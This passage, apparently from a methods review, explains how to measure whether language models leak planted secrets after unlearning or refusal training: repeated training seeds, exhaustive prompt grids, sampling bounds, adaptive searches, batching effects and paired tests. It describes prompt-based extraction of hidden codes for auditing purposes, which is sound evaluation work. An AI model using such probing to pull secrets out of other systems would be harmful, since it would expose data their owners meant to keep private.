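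For Random Labels in the sub-class task, the unlearning runs contributed six times as much variance as the trained models, so training is not always the main source. The variance figures are averages over five or ten forgotten classes, which differed greatly. For the corrected SSD, the average variance was 455 and the standard deviation across classes was 529, so a few classes probably account for much of the average.

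Lanyon and colleagues calculated how many trained models a study would need for a 95% interval two points wide. In the full-class tasks, the average number was 1,749 for the corrected SSD, 184 for UNSIR and 12 for Bad Teacher. An interval ten points wide needs a twenty-fifth as many, or about 70 for the corrected SSD and 8 for UNSIR. All these figures are based on a normal distribution, which Lanyon and colleagues warn may be unreliable when forget accuracy is near zero.

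### Why more unlearning runs cannot replace more trained models

The two parts of the variance lead to a simple formula. Suppose a team trains I models and runs the unlearning J times on each. The score of run j on model i is

$$Z_{ij} = \mu + t_i + u_{ij}$$

Here μ is the true average, t is how far trained model i lies above or below it, and u is the further deviation of one unlearning run. Their variances are σ_t² and σ_u². When the team averages the J scores from one model, the u terms partly cancel and their variance falls to σ_u²/J. The term t is the same in all J scores, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The average over I independent models then has variance

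$$\text{Var}(\bar{Z}) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J}\right)$$

This is the general variance formula for clustered data, with trained models as the clusters. If I = 1, the variance stays above σ_t² no matter how large J is, because only increasing I reduces both terms.

The formula assumes that every unlearning run has its own seed. If a team reuses seeds 1 to 10 for each trained model, the runs with seed 1 may use the examples in the same order and are no longer independent. Lanyon and colleagues avoid this by numbering the runs consecutively across all models.

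Extra unlearning runs can still be worthwhile when training is expensive. Let c_t be the cost of training one model and c_u the cost of one unlearning run with its test. A budget C pays for I = C/(c_t + Jc_u) models, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Z}) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_t^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J}\right)(c_t + J c_u)$$

After multiplying out, only two terms contain J. The term σ_t²c_uJ grows with J, and σ_u²c_t/J shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

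$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_t^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_u}}$$

Lanyon and colleagues round this up to a whole number. For a deterministic method σ_u² is zero, and one run per model is enough.

As an invented case, suppose that training takes 30 minutes and unlearning with its test takes 5. The leakage rate on a fixed list of secrets and prompts has a variance of 4 squared percentage points between trained models and 6 between unlearning runs. The best J is then √(6/4 × 30/5) = 3. With 12 hours of computing, the team could choose among these plans:

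| Trained models | Unlearning runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.71 points |
| 16 | 3 | 0.61 points |
| 9 | 10 | 0.71 points |
| 1 | 138 | 2.01 points |

The last plan is the worst, but it would look like the best because the team would calculate its standard error from the spread of the 138 scores alone and get 0.21 points, about a tenth of the real value. The other three plans differ little, so a rough guess at the two variances is enough to choose a sensible J. In the image experiments, the recommended J averaged between 1 and 5 for every method, partly because Lanyon and colleagues allowed 180 seconds for evaluating each unlearned model.

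### 512 runs from one model in 2023

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In it, 1,121 teams submitted methods for making a model that guesses ages from photographs forget some of the people in its training data. The organizers ran each submission 512 times, always from the same trained model, and compared the results with those of 512 models retrained without those people's data. Methods scored well if their results had the same distribution as those of the retrained models.

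Afterwards, the organizers tested the leading methods more thoroughly. In the version that needed the most compute, they measured each method 20 times, using 1,024 newly trained models and 1,024 newly retrained models each time, for a total of 20,480 of each. They also tried bootstrapping from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind, reusing a single set of 1,024 for all 20 measurements, and using the competition's setup with one trained model.

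Most versions gave similar scores and the same ranking, except the one with a single trained model, which underestimated how well the Fanchuan team's method made models forget. That method added no noise of its own, and Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that its runs from a single starting point could not cover the whole range of retrained models. Lanyon and colleagues later wrote that these experiments used single training seeds, which is true of the competition but not of the follow-up.

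Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (*Deep Unlearn*, 2024) tested 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, starting each method from ten trained models. Results varied between training seeds even with the same settings and forget set. Cadet and colleagues counted a method as failing a task if it did not produce ten usable models, and one method failed all nine tasks. A leakage study needs a similar rule, because leaving out failed runs would make a method look more consistent than it is.

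### Repeated runs with language models

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's invented authors with five training seeds, then ran each unlearning method once on each of the five resulting models, using 1% of the authors as the forget set. For gradient ascent and one other method, the scores for both forgetting and performance on the retained material varied across seeds over nearly the full possible range.

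The wide range of forgetting scores is only limited evidence that the quality of unlearning varied between runs. TOFU's forgetting score is a p-value from a comparison with a retrained reference model. If an unlearned model's answers had the same distribution as the reference's, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so even perfect unlearning would produce scattered scores. The variation in retained performance does not have this problem. But with one unlearning run per trained model, the test cannot separate variation caused by training from variation caused by unlearning, and five models are too few to estimate the total variation well.

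Other studies of language models vary in how much of the procedure they repeat. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) repeated the full pipeline with five fine-tuning seeds for each type of model. For each seed, the researchers fine-tuned a new model and a new retrained reference, then ran all the unlearning methods again. This is nearly enough repetition to support a claim about a method, but three details probably make the reported spread too small. The unlearning seed was always 0, so the spread doesn't include variation from that seed. A run continued only if the model and its reference clearly differed on the forget set. The study also reports the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four and is therefore 11% lower than the usual estimate.

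Many studies repeat only the unlearning. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), all three seeds start from one published checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for three "training seeds", but these are seeds for the unlearning runs. Readers therefore have to check what a seed controlled rather than rely on its label.

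*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tested its method with three unlearning seeds on each of two language models. On one of them, the ROUGE-L score on the forget set averaged 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper concludes that the result is due to the method rather than to chance in a single training run. Three unlearning seeds can support this conclusion for the two fine-tuned models the experiments started from, but not for other models fine-tuned in the same way.

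Seed variation can also be small compared with the effect being measured. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a new training term to an existing unlearning method and compared the two versions on TOFU with three seeds. The new term raised the overall score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds. Even with the t multiplier of 4.3 for three seeds, the 95% confidence interval is 0.093 to 0.107. The paper calls these training seeds too, but it measures later recovery of the facts against a single fine-tuned model, which suggests that all three runs started from that model.

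### The same data in a different order

Two models trained on the same data can respond differently to unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves this for linear regression trained in two stages. One model learns dataset A and then B, and the other learns them in the reverse order. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

Let Δ be the difference between the two models' weights. Each step of gradient ascent moves a model's weights in proportion to its current errors on the forget set. Subtracting one model's update from the other's removes the correct answers from the equation and leaves

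$$\Delta_t = (I + M)\,\Delta_{t-1}, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X$$

where I is the identity matrix, X holds the k examples in the forget set and η is the step size. The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set therefore grows by a roughly constant factor with each step. With a factor of 1.05, it doubles in about 14 steps and is more than 11 times as large after 50. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can still behave like the retrained reference. The proof covers only methods that use nothing but the forget set, so it does not apply to the many methods that also train on retained data.

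The researchers then fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, learning about TOFU's invented authors, doing school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept their order. The researchers then tried to remove the refusals from all the models through unlearning.

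Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last, which the paper calls the recency effect. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, the log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first but by only 2.9 when they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

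Because computing was expensive, the researchers repeated the experiment with several seeds only on small models, so chance may account for some of the differences in the larger ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the recency effect itself. With gradient ascent, the last position was the slowest in all five models, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand.

The four-seed check from the first section used Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each training order, the 95% interval for the average log-probability of the refusals widened steadily as unlearning continued, as one would expect if unlearning amplifies small initial differences. A team that measures variation between models after 10 steps therefore can't assume the same variation after 50, and would do better to measure it at the step where it will stop unlearning.

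The training order can also change which wordings leak. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned two unsafe replies and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in all six orders. The researchers then made it unlearn one of the unsafe replies. The other unsafe reply also became less likely than the refusal, but only in two of the six orders. A leakage test that used only the unlearned reply would not have detected this difference.

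*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) finds that the result of successive edits to a model depends on their order, more so when the edited concepts overlap. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies the choice of order for a batch of deletion requests on one trained model. If a developer deletes secrets one at a time as requests arrive, a test that deletes them all together measures a different procedure.

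### What counts as a new model instance

*SUPREME* (2026) compared image unlearning methods over ten training seeds. Each seed changed the initial weights, the data order, the choice of forget set and the randomness inside the unlearning method. For some methods, the result from a single seed could differ from the ten-seed average by tens of percentage points. Because all four factors changed together, the results don't show which one caused the difference. In *Unmerge* (2026), the seed changed only the initial weights.

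Fine-tuning a language model starts from pre-trained weights, so the seed mainly sets the order of the examples. Even this order can matter for individual secrets. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tried to detect whether particular texts had been in a model's training data. Changing the seed that set the data order could easily flip the verdict on a single text, and texts from early in training were harder to detect.

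How far a claim can reach depends on what the team repeats:

| What the team repeats | What stays the same | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning only | The trained model | The method works on this trained model |
| Fine-tuning and unlearning | The pre-trained model and the order of stages | The method removes facts that were fine-tuned into this pre-trained model in this way |
| Fine-tuning with the stages in other orders | The pre-trained model | The result holds for the training histories tested |
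| Pre-training and everything after it | The training recipe | The method works on models from this recipe |
| The whole study on other model families | The unlearning method | The result holds for these named families |

Model families such as Llama and Qwen are fixed units, like the named systems in Messing's argument. A study can report results for each family separately, with intervals computed from repeated training within that family.

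### The cost of repeating training

Pre-training a large language model 20 times to get a confidence interval would be too expensive, but Lanyon and colleagues argue that the pre-training can stay fixed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU took them about ten minutes, roughly as long as training their image classifier, so 20 models would take less than four hours. Training time rises quickly with model size, however. In the experiments on training order, the full four-stage fine-tuning took about two hours on four H100 processors for a model with 1 billion parameters and a day for one with 14 billion.

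Repeating the fine-tuning does not show how well a method removes facts that a model learned during pre-training. Such facts may occur in many documents and wordings, and Krishnan and colleagues found that more frequent facts are harder to remove. However, a planted secret is usually the last thing the model learned before unlearning, and the recency effect means that recently learned material tends to be the slowest to unlearn. Planted secrets could therefore be either easier or harder to remove than facts from pre-training, and adding fine-tuning seeds would not show which.

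Repeating only the last stage of pre-training takes less compute than repeating all of it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from the released OLMo 2 checkpoint from just before the final training stage and added documents to the data. The documents came in similar pairs, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair to include and which to hold out. The study was about detecting training data, but researchers could plant secrets for an unlearning test in the same way. They would need several runs to estimate how much the results vary.

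Repeated pre-training runs are already available for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to a public family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. A team could try to remove the same facts from all ten models of one size and treat them as ten independent units. The result would apply to small models trained with that recipe, and extending it to a much larger model would still require judgment.

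## Audits with planted secrets in which every prompt was checked

Repeated training shows how much leakage varies between models, but testers still tried only some of the prompts people might use on each model. To find out what a limited set of prompts misses, testers need secrets with known wording and a list of possible prompts short enough to try in full.

### Secrets with a known wording

A planted secret, or canary, is a made-up string that researchers add to a model's training data so they know exactly what a leak would look like. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into the training text of a small language model, and the trained model gave this sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with any other number they could have inserted.

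A random string avoids two difficulties with TOFU's invented authors. The leak detector can search for the exact string instead of judging meaning, and a model that never saw the string has practically no chance of guessing it. Feng and Stiller used secrets of 16 characters drawn from 32 letters and digits, which allows about 10²⁴ strings. As a check, they gave their prompts to models that had never seen the secrets, and none of the 65,536 answers contained one.

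A tester can also measure how highly a model ranks a planted secret, even if it never writes the secret out. If the secret has rank r among K possible strings, ordered by the probability the model gives them, its exposure is log₂K − log₂r. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes during fine-tuning and measures exposure separately from actual recovery, which is all that a leakage rate counts. A code can have high exposure without being recovered, because the ranking compares only possible codes and the model may give a higher probability to text that isn't a code.

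### A grid of 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to learn access codes for invented projects and to refuse requests for them. They used three refusal levels, and each higher level added refusals for another kind of request. Each model had eight secrets at each level, which gave 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model.

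Each prompt combined one of eight role framings, one of eight requests, one of eight answer formats and one of eight descriptions of the circumstances. That gives 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret, and Feng and Stiller ran all of them with greedy decoding. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained the whole secret, either directly or in a common text encoding. Thirty of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt:

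| Model and refusal level | Secrets that leaked | Leaks in 32,768 answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, level 2 | 5 of 8 | 217 | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, level 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, level 4 | 2 of 8 | 46 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-32B, level 2 | 8 of 8 | 1,084 | 3.31% |
| Qwen3-32B, level 3 | 7 of 8 | 997 | 3.04% |
| Qwen3-32B, level 4 | 8 of 8 | 141 | 0.43% |

Of 196,608 answers, 2,485 (1.3%) leaked. Five of the 30 leaking pairs produced 74% of these leaks. Another 13 leaked on seven prompts or fewer, including four that leaked on exactly one.

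Feng and Stiller did not try to unlearn the secrets, so these counts describe refusal training. *Position* (2026) objects to papers that use the word "unlearning" for both refusal training and knowledge removal. The two may be more similar in practice than the terms imply, since the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that many unlearning methods suppress a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), Che, Xu and Yuan ran two unlearning methods until a checker reported the content forgotten, yet attempts to recover planted secrets still succeeded 81% to 100% of the time.

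The sampling calculations that follow also apply to unlearned models, because they need only a fixed list of prompts with one fixed verdict each. Finding out how thinly leaks are spread after unlearning would require checking every prompt on unlearned models. Such a study should also repeat the training, since Feng and Stiller used only one training seed. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an audit that repeats it. Each run randomly chooses which data to forget, trains and unlearns a new model, and tests how well an auditor can tell from that model which data were chosen.

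### The chance of missing every leak

Suppose that w of N prompts leak, and a tester picks B different prompts at random. All selections of B prompts are equally likely. A selection misses every leak if all of its prompts come from the N − w clean ones, so the chance of a miss is the number of such selections divided by the number of all selections:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-w}{B} \Big/ \binom{N}{B} = \prod_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{N-B-i}{N-i}$$

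Each factor in the product on the right corresponds to one leaking prompt. The first leaking prompt is among the N − B unselected prompts with probability (N − B)/N. If it is, the second is among the remaining unselected ones with probability (N − B − 1)/(N − 1), and so on.

With a single leaking prompt, only the first factor remains, and the chance of finding the leak is simply B/N. A 95% chance requires 0.95 × 4,096 = 3,891.2 prompts, which rounds up to 3,892. More leaks make detection much easier:

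| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |
| 46 | 5.05% | 257 |

Feng and Stiller averaged this probability over the 30 leaking pairs and found that 256 random prompts would miss every leak for an expected 41% of them, or about 12 pairs. The 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts account for more than 10 of those 12.

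The formula also gives an upper bound on w, the number of leaking prompts, when a test finds no leaks. The bound is the largest w for which the probability of finding no leaks is at least 5%. For a test of 256 prompts, this probability is 5.05% at w = 46 and 4.73% at w = 47. At 95% confidence, up to 46 prompts, or 1.12% of the list, could therefore still leak.

The binomial formula, which allows the same prompt to be drawn twice, gives an upper bound of 47 leaking prompts. The two bounds diverge when the test covers most of the list. After 3,892 clean prompts, the bound without replacement is zero, while the binomial bound is still three. Checking all 4,096 prompts eliminates sampling error. A tester who sees only the verdicts can't be certain any sooner, because any unchecked prompt might leak.

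The number of leaks in the sample follows a hypergeometric distribution, the counterpart of the binomial for draws without replacement. If the sample contains leaks, an auditor can estimate the total number in the list using the exact intervals from Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, which have the smallest possible average size.

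### Three questions about the same answers

A tester might want to know whether any prompt reveals a given secret, what share of prompts reveal it, or what share of secrets leak somewhere. For Qwen3-32B at refusal level 4, the results look very different:

| Question | What the interval counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does any prompt on the list reveal this secret? | No interval after a complete check | Yes, for each of the eight secrets |
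| What share of the listed prompts reveal this secret? | Prompts, drawn without replacement; no interval after a complete check | Between 0.02% and 1.3%, depending on the secret |
| What is the average share for secrets of this kind? | Secrets, with the t multiplier | 0.43%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 0.9% |
| What share of secrets of this kind leak somewhere on the list? | Secrets, with the Clopper-Pearson bound | 8 of 8, so at least 69% with 95% confidence |

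At a leakage rate of 0.43%, someone who tried every prompt on the list would still recover all eight secrets. One leaking prompt in 4,096 is enough to reveal a secret, but it barely raises the average over prompts. The average and the share of secrets that leak can also move in opposite directions. Between levels 3 and 4, the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that leaked fell by a factor of seven, while the number of secrets that leaked rose from seven to eight.

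For Qwen3-8B at level 3, none of the 32,768 answers leaked a secret, but they concern only eight secrets. At 95% confidence, up to 31% of secrets of this kind could still leak on at least one prompt in the list. The 48 pairs can't be counted as independent secrets to get a tighter bound, because each model has the same eight secrets at all three levels.

Testing only a sample of prompts underestimates the share of secrets that leak. With 256 random prompts per secret, a tester would expect to catch 3.8 of the eight secrets that leaked from Qwen3-32B at level 4. A binomial interval around that count would estimate how many secrets leak within 256 random prompts. Only the lower end of that interval is also a valid bound on how many leak across the whole list of prompts.

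The share of secrets that leak on at least one prompt also depends on the number of prompts, since each additional prompt gives a secret another chance to leak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize comparisons of attack success rates in which one rate counts the best of many attempts and the other counts single attempts. They liken this to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. The worst-case score of Singh and colleagues likewise depends on how many paraphrases they tried.

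A complete check also covers only the prompts on the list. Feng and Stiller's 4,096 prompts combine 32 components, eight of each type. For a claim about how people in general word their requests, the number of independent examples is closer to eight than to 4,096.

### Prompts chosen in response to earlier answers

Many audits use an automated search that chooses new prompts based on the model's earlier answers. Leaks found this way are real, but the share of the search's prompts that leaked does not estimate the overall share. The binomial and hypergeometric formulas do not apply, because they assume that the choice of prompts does not depend on the answers. Stopping at the first leak distorts the count further. A search that finds no leaks also gives no upper bound on the share of all prompts that leak, because it did not skip the remaining prompts at random.

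Feng and Stiller used their complete records to compare two ways of selecting 256 of the 4,096 prompts for each secret: at random, and by a rule that chose prompts based on earlier verdicts. A random selection finds on average 6.25% of a secret's leaking prompts, while the rule typically found 28%. A tester who treated the rule's selection as random would overestimate the number of leaking prompts by an average factor of about 4.4.

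The reactive rule was no better than random selection at finding which secrets leak. It typically missed every leak for 43% of the leaking pairs, compared with an expected 41% for random selection. The rule has no successes to guide its selection until the first leak is found.

A tester can compute an interval by treating each whole search as one observation. In a separate experiment, Feng and Stiller ran a search of up to 256 prompts on each of 423 secret-model pairs. Averaged over the 57 models, the search failed to recover 51% of the secrets, with a 95% bootstrap interval over models of 44% to 58%. This interval describes how often this particular search fails within 256 prompts. It may be too narrow because the bootstrap resampled models individually, although some were closely related, and because the search ran with only one seed.

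Feng and Stiller had results from both the search and the complete grid for 30 pairs. The search missed 15 of these secrets, but ten of those leaked somewhere in the grid. The search also recovered one secret that never leaked in the grid when the prompts ran one at a time.

### The same prompt in a different batch

That last secret did leak once when the grid ran in batches of eight. Test software often processes several prompts together to save time, and Feng and Stiller ran the whole grid both ways. The totals were almost identical, with 2,489 leaks in batches and 2,485 one at a time. But 173 leaks occurred only in batches and 169 only one at a time, so the results differed in 342 of the 2,658 cases that leaked in either run, or 13%. One secret leaked in batches but not one at a time, which reduced the number of leaking pairs from 31 to 30.

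Small numerical differences remain even under greedy decoding. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In fast software, the order depends on the shape of the calculation, which depends on the batch. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

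The effect does not necessarily grow with batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in one test, Qwen3-8B answered a prompt differently in a batch of eight copies than when run alone, starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the same answer as the single run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy under greedy decoding varied most with bf16, the 16-bit number format that Feng and Stiller used, and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

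A bootstrap over stored answers leaves this variation out, because each prompt's verdict comes from a single run. Repeating the run under identical conditions does not reveal it either. Feng and Stiller repeated all the single-prompt runs and got the same 196,608 answers. Their two conditions also used different code to run the model, so batch size may not be the only cause of the disagreements.

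Unlearned models can be sensitive to larger changes in how they produce an answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, planted a phrase about each of 60 invented authors in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After unlearning with NPO, the model still completed 60% of the phrases when given their first few words. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a short fixed text, the rate fell to 37%. With a second seed, the same replacement raised the rate to 100%. Their bootstrap resampled the 60 invented authors, so its intervals don't account for variation from changing the reasoning or the seed.

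If people will use a model under only one set of running conditions, a team can treat those conditions as fixed and test under them. Otherwise, it has to run the same prompts under several sets of conditions. For an average leakage rate, conditions are then another crossed factor, like models and secrets. To test whether a secret can leak at all, the team can count it as leaking if the model reveals it under any of the conditions.

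## Paired comparisons of leakage before and after unlearning or ablation

To measure how much unlearning reduced leakage, a tester gives the model the same prompts about the same secrets before and after unlearning, under the same running conditions, and takes the difference between the two leakage rates. The rate after unlearning is not enough by itself, because the model may have leaked little to begin with.

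### Differences within each secret

For each secret s, let B be the share of its prompts that leaked before unlearning and A the share that leaked afterwards. The effect is the average difference over the S secrets:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (B_s - A_s), \qquad SE = \frac{\text{SD of the differences}}{\sqrt{S}}$$

Suppose average leakage across 20 secrets falls from 60% to 20%, and the differences for individual secrets have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference is 35/√20, or 7.8 points. With the t multiplier of 2.1 for 20 secrets, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 40 ± 16 points, or 24 to 56 points. This interval applies only to secrets of this kind in this one model.

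A tester who ignores the pairing treats the 20 rates before and the 20 rates after as if they came from unrelated secrets. If each group has a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error becomes 11.1 points and the result is 40 plus or minus 22. Miller gives the formula that connects the two calculations, in which r is the correlation between the secrets' rates before and after:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = SE_B^2 + SE_A^2 - 2\,r\,SE_B\,SE_A$$

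Here r is 0.5, so pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of secrets would. (Miller reports a reduction of one third for an example with this correlation, but the formula gives one half.) Pairing gains nothing if no secret leaks after unlearning, because the later results don't vary and so can't correlate with the earlier ones. The uncertainty in the effect is then the uncertainty in the earlier leakage rate.

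Pairing also requires that both evaluations use the same questions. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on choosing which parameters to change during unlearning, acknowledges that some of its margins on TOFU are not direct paired estimates, because they combine results from different evaluation sets.

The paired bootstrap resamples the 20 differences B − A, so each secret's two rates stay together. In the invented example, it gives an interval of roughly 25 to 55 points, slightly narrower than the t interval. A team that has applied unlearning to several trained models can compute a difference for each model and secret, then apply the Multi-Bootstrap to the resulting table. The two rates in each difference must come from the same trained model, before and after unlearning.

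### McNemar's test

Suppose the tester has only one prompt per secret. Of the 20 secrets, 12 leaked before unlearning and 4 afterwards. Three leaked both times, seven leaked neither time, nine leaked only before and one leaked only after. McNemar's test uses only the ten secrets whose result changed. If unlearning made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, as in a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 22 give a split at least as uneven as nine to one, so the p-value is 2.1%.

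A common approximation compares (9 − 1)²/(9 + 1) = 6.4 with a chi-squared distribution and gives a p-value of 1.1%. The exact test is safer when few verdicts changed, and the two p-values can fall on opposite sides of 5% even in large tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two language models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave a p-value of 4.9%, and the exact test gave 5.4%.

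McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten prompts about the same secret are not. If the example had used ten prompts per secret, and all ten had given the same verdict, the counts would become 90 and 10. The p-value would drop from 2% to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, even though the test covered no additional secrets.

Clustering can also have a large effect in real data. Kotawala examined whether MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were enough to separate neighboring models in its top ten. They were too few for four of the nine pairs when the calculation treated questions as independent, and for six when it grouped them by subject. A tester with several prompts per secret should therefore compute one difference per secret and apply the t interval or the paired bootstrap to those differences.

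### A comparison on 184 targets

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* compares two unlearned versions of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. For one version, the researchers unlearned only the requested examples. For the other, they also unlearned related training examples, though less strongly, using a graph that linked examples with similar content.

A separate language model, given only the original question and answer, wrote four new questions about each of 184 facts from TOFU. Both unlearned models answered all 736 questions. The first leaked on 74.2% of them and the second on 61.7%, a difference of 12.5 points. A paired bootstrap that resampled whole facts gave a 95% interval of 8.0 to 17.3 points for this difference.

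The paper also reports a McNemar p-value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. The two percentages correspond to 546 and 454 leaks in 736 answers, so the researchers apparently paired the results by question instead of by fact. The width of the bootstrap interval, which allows for clustering, implies a p-value nearer 10⁻⁷. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion here, but it could matter for a weaker result. With the detector used for the paper's main results, the new questions gave leakage rates of 96.2% and 93.5%, with a McNemar p-value of 0.019. The same allowance for clustering would raise that p-value to about 0.03.

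This 2.7-point difference is far smaller than the main result, a 46.5-point difference. There, the same detector gave 93.3% and 46.8% on prompts written from the researchers' own templates. An interval over facts doesn't measure how much the effect depends on prompt style, because it keeps that style fixed.

The interval may also be too narrow. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 184 facts could come from as few as ten authors, and facts about the same author may not be independent. The study used only one training seed, so the interval also excludes variation between seeds, as the paper acknowledges. For future studies with several seeds, the paper recommends paired intervals over targets and a correction for testing several baselines.

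### Subtracting the damage from random ablation

Ablation needs a further comparison, with random parts of the same size disabled instead. Disabling almost any part of a model can harm it, and a damaged model may leak less only because it answers everything badly. For example, disabling ten chosen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) might cut leakage from 60% to 20%. If disabling ten random heads cuts it to 50% on average, the effect specific to the chosen heads is 30 points instead of 40.

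The random sets of heads are also sampled. If the drop in leakage varies across R random sets with a standard deviation of σ_R, averaging over them adds σ_R²/R to the variance of the estimated effect. With five sets and a standard deviation of 8 points, this contributes a standard error of 3.6 points. If the secrets contribute 7.8 points as before, the total standard error is 8.6 points. More prompts would not reduce the random sets' contribution.

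A tester may also want to know whether the chosen heads are unusual. If k of R random sets reduce leakage at least as much as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{R+1}$$

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) repeated its random choice of heads five times. Five sets give a rough average, but the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17%. A p-value of 5% requires at least 19 sets.

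Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared selected attention heads with random sets in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang disabled each head in turn and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right word. The five heads with the largest drops on 100 examples had an average drop of 0.412 on another 100, with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474. Random sets of five averaged 0.029, and random sets from the same layers as the selected heads averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412.

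These figures average the results from disabling one head at a time, so they do not show the effect of disabling all five together. Other pathways in a model can compensate for a missing part (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025), so the joint effect could be quite different.

It is also unclear whether the five heads matter especially for copying. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and got 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078 against random sets of heads. A larger rerun, planned in advance, gave 0.056 and a p-value of 0.27. A leakage study can make the same check by subtracting the drop in correct answers on the retain set from the drop in leakage. This works only if the retain-set score starts high enough to fall. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so Huang used log-probabilities, which could still go down.

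Huang's study started from code with an error that resampling prompts would not have revealed. The code set values to zero after the model had mixed the outputs of all heads, so it did not disable single heads. The effects it produced had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The result also depends on where the random parts are drawn from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits, sets of connections that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for particular tasks. They compared removing each circuit with removing each of 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passed if removing it did more damage than removing at least 96 of the random ones. All four passed when the random circuits were drawn only from outside the tested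 circuit, but one failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

### Choosing the part on different secrets

If a tester tests many parts of a model and reports the one with the largest effect, the estimate will usually be too high. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, describes this bias, known as the winner's curse. Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect on leakage, and the estimate for each has an independent standard error of 5 points. The largest estimate will average about 13 points, but new estimates for the same head on new secrets would average zero. The same bias affects checks of whether an effect is specific, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites it as a reason not to choose where to intervene by the size of a pilot effect.

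The remedy is to select the part using some secrets and estimate its effect using others. *ObserverBench* (2026) does this with prompts. The researchers selected eight of a model's 784 heads on one set of prompts and tested them on 256 other prompts. They paired each head with a control from the same layer, matched on properties observable without disabling anything. The selected heads had a much larger effect than the controls, and the interval for the paired difference excluded zero.

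For leakage, the tester should usually split the data by secret, because other prompts about a secret used in the selection would still favor the chosen part. If the claim concerns only a fixed list of secrets, the tester can select on some prompts about them and estimate on the others, but the result then applies only to those secrets.

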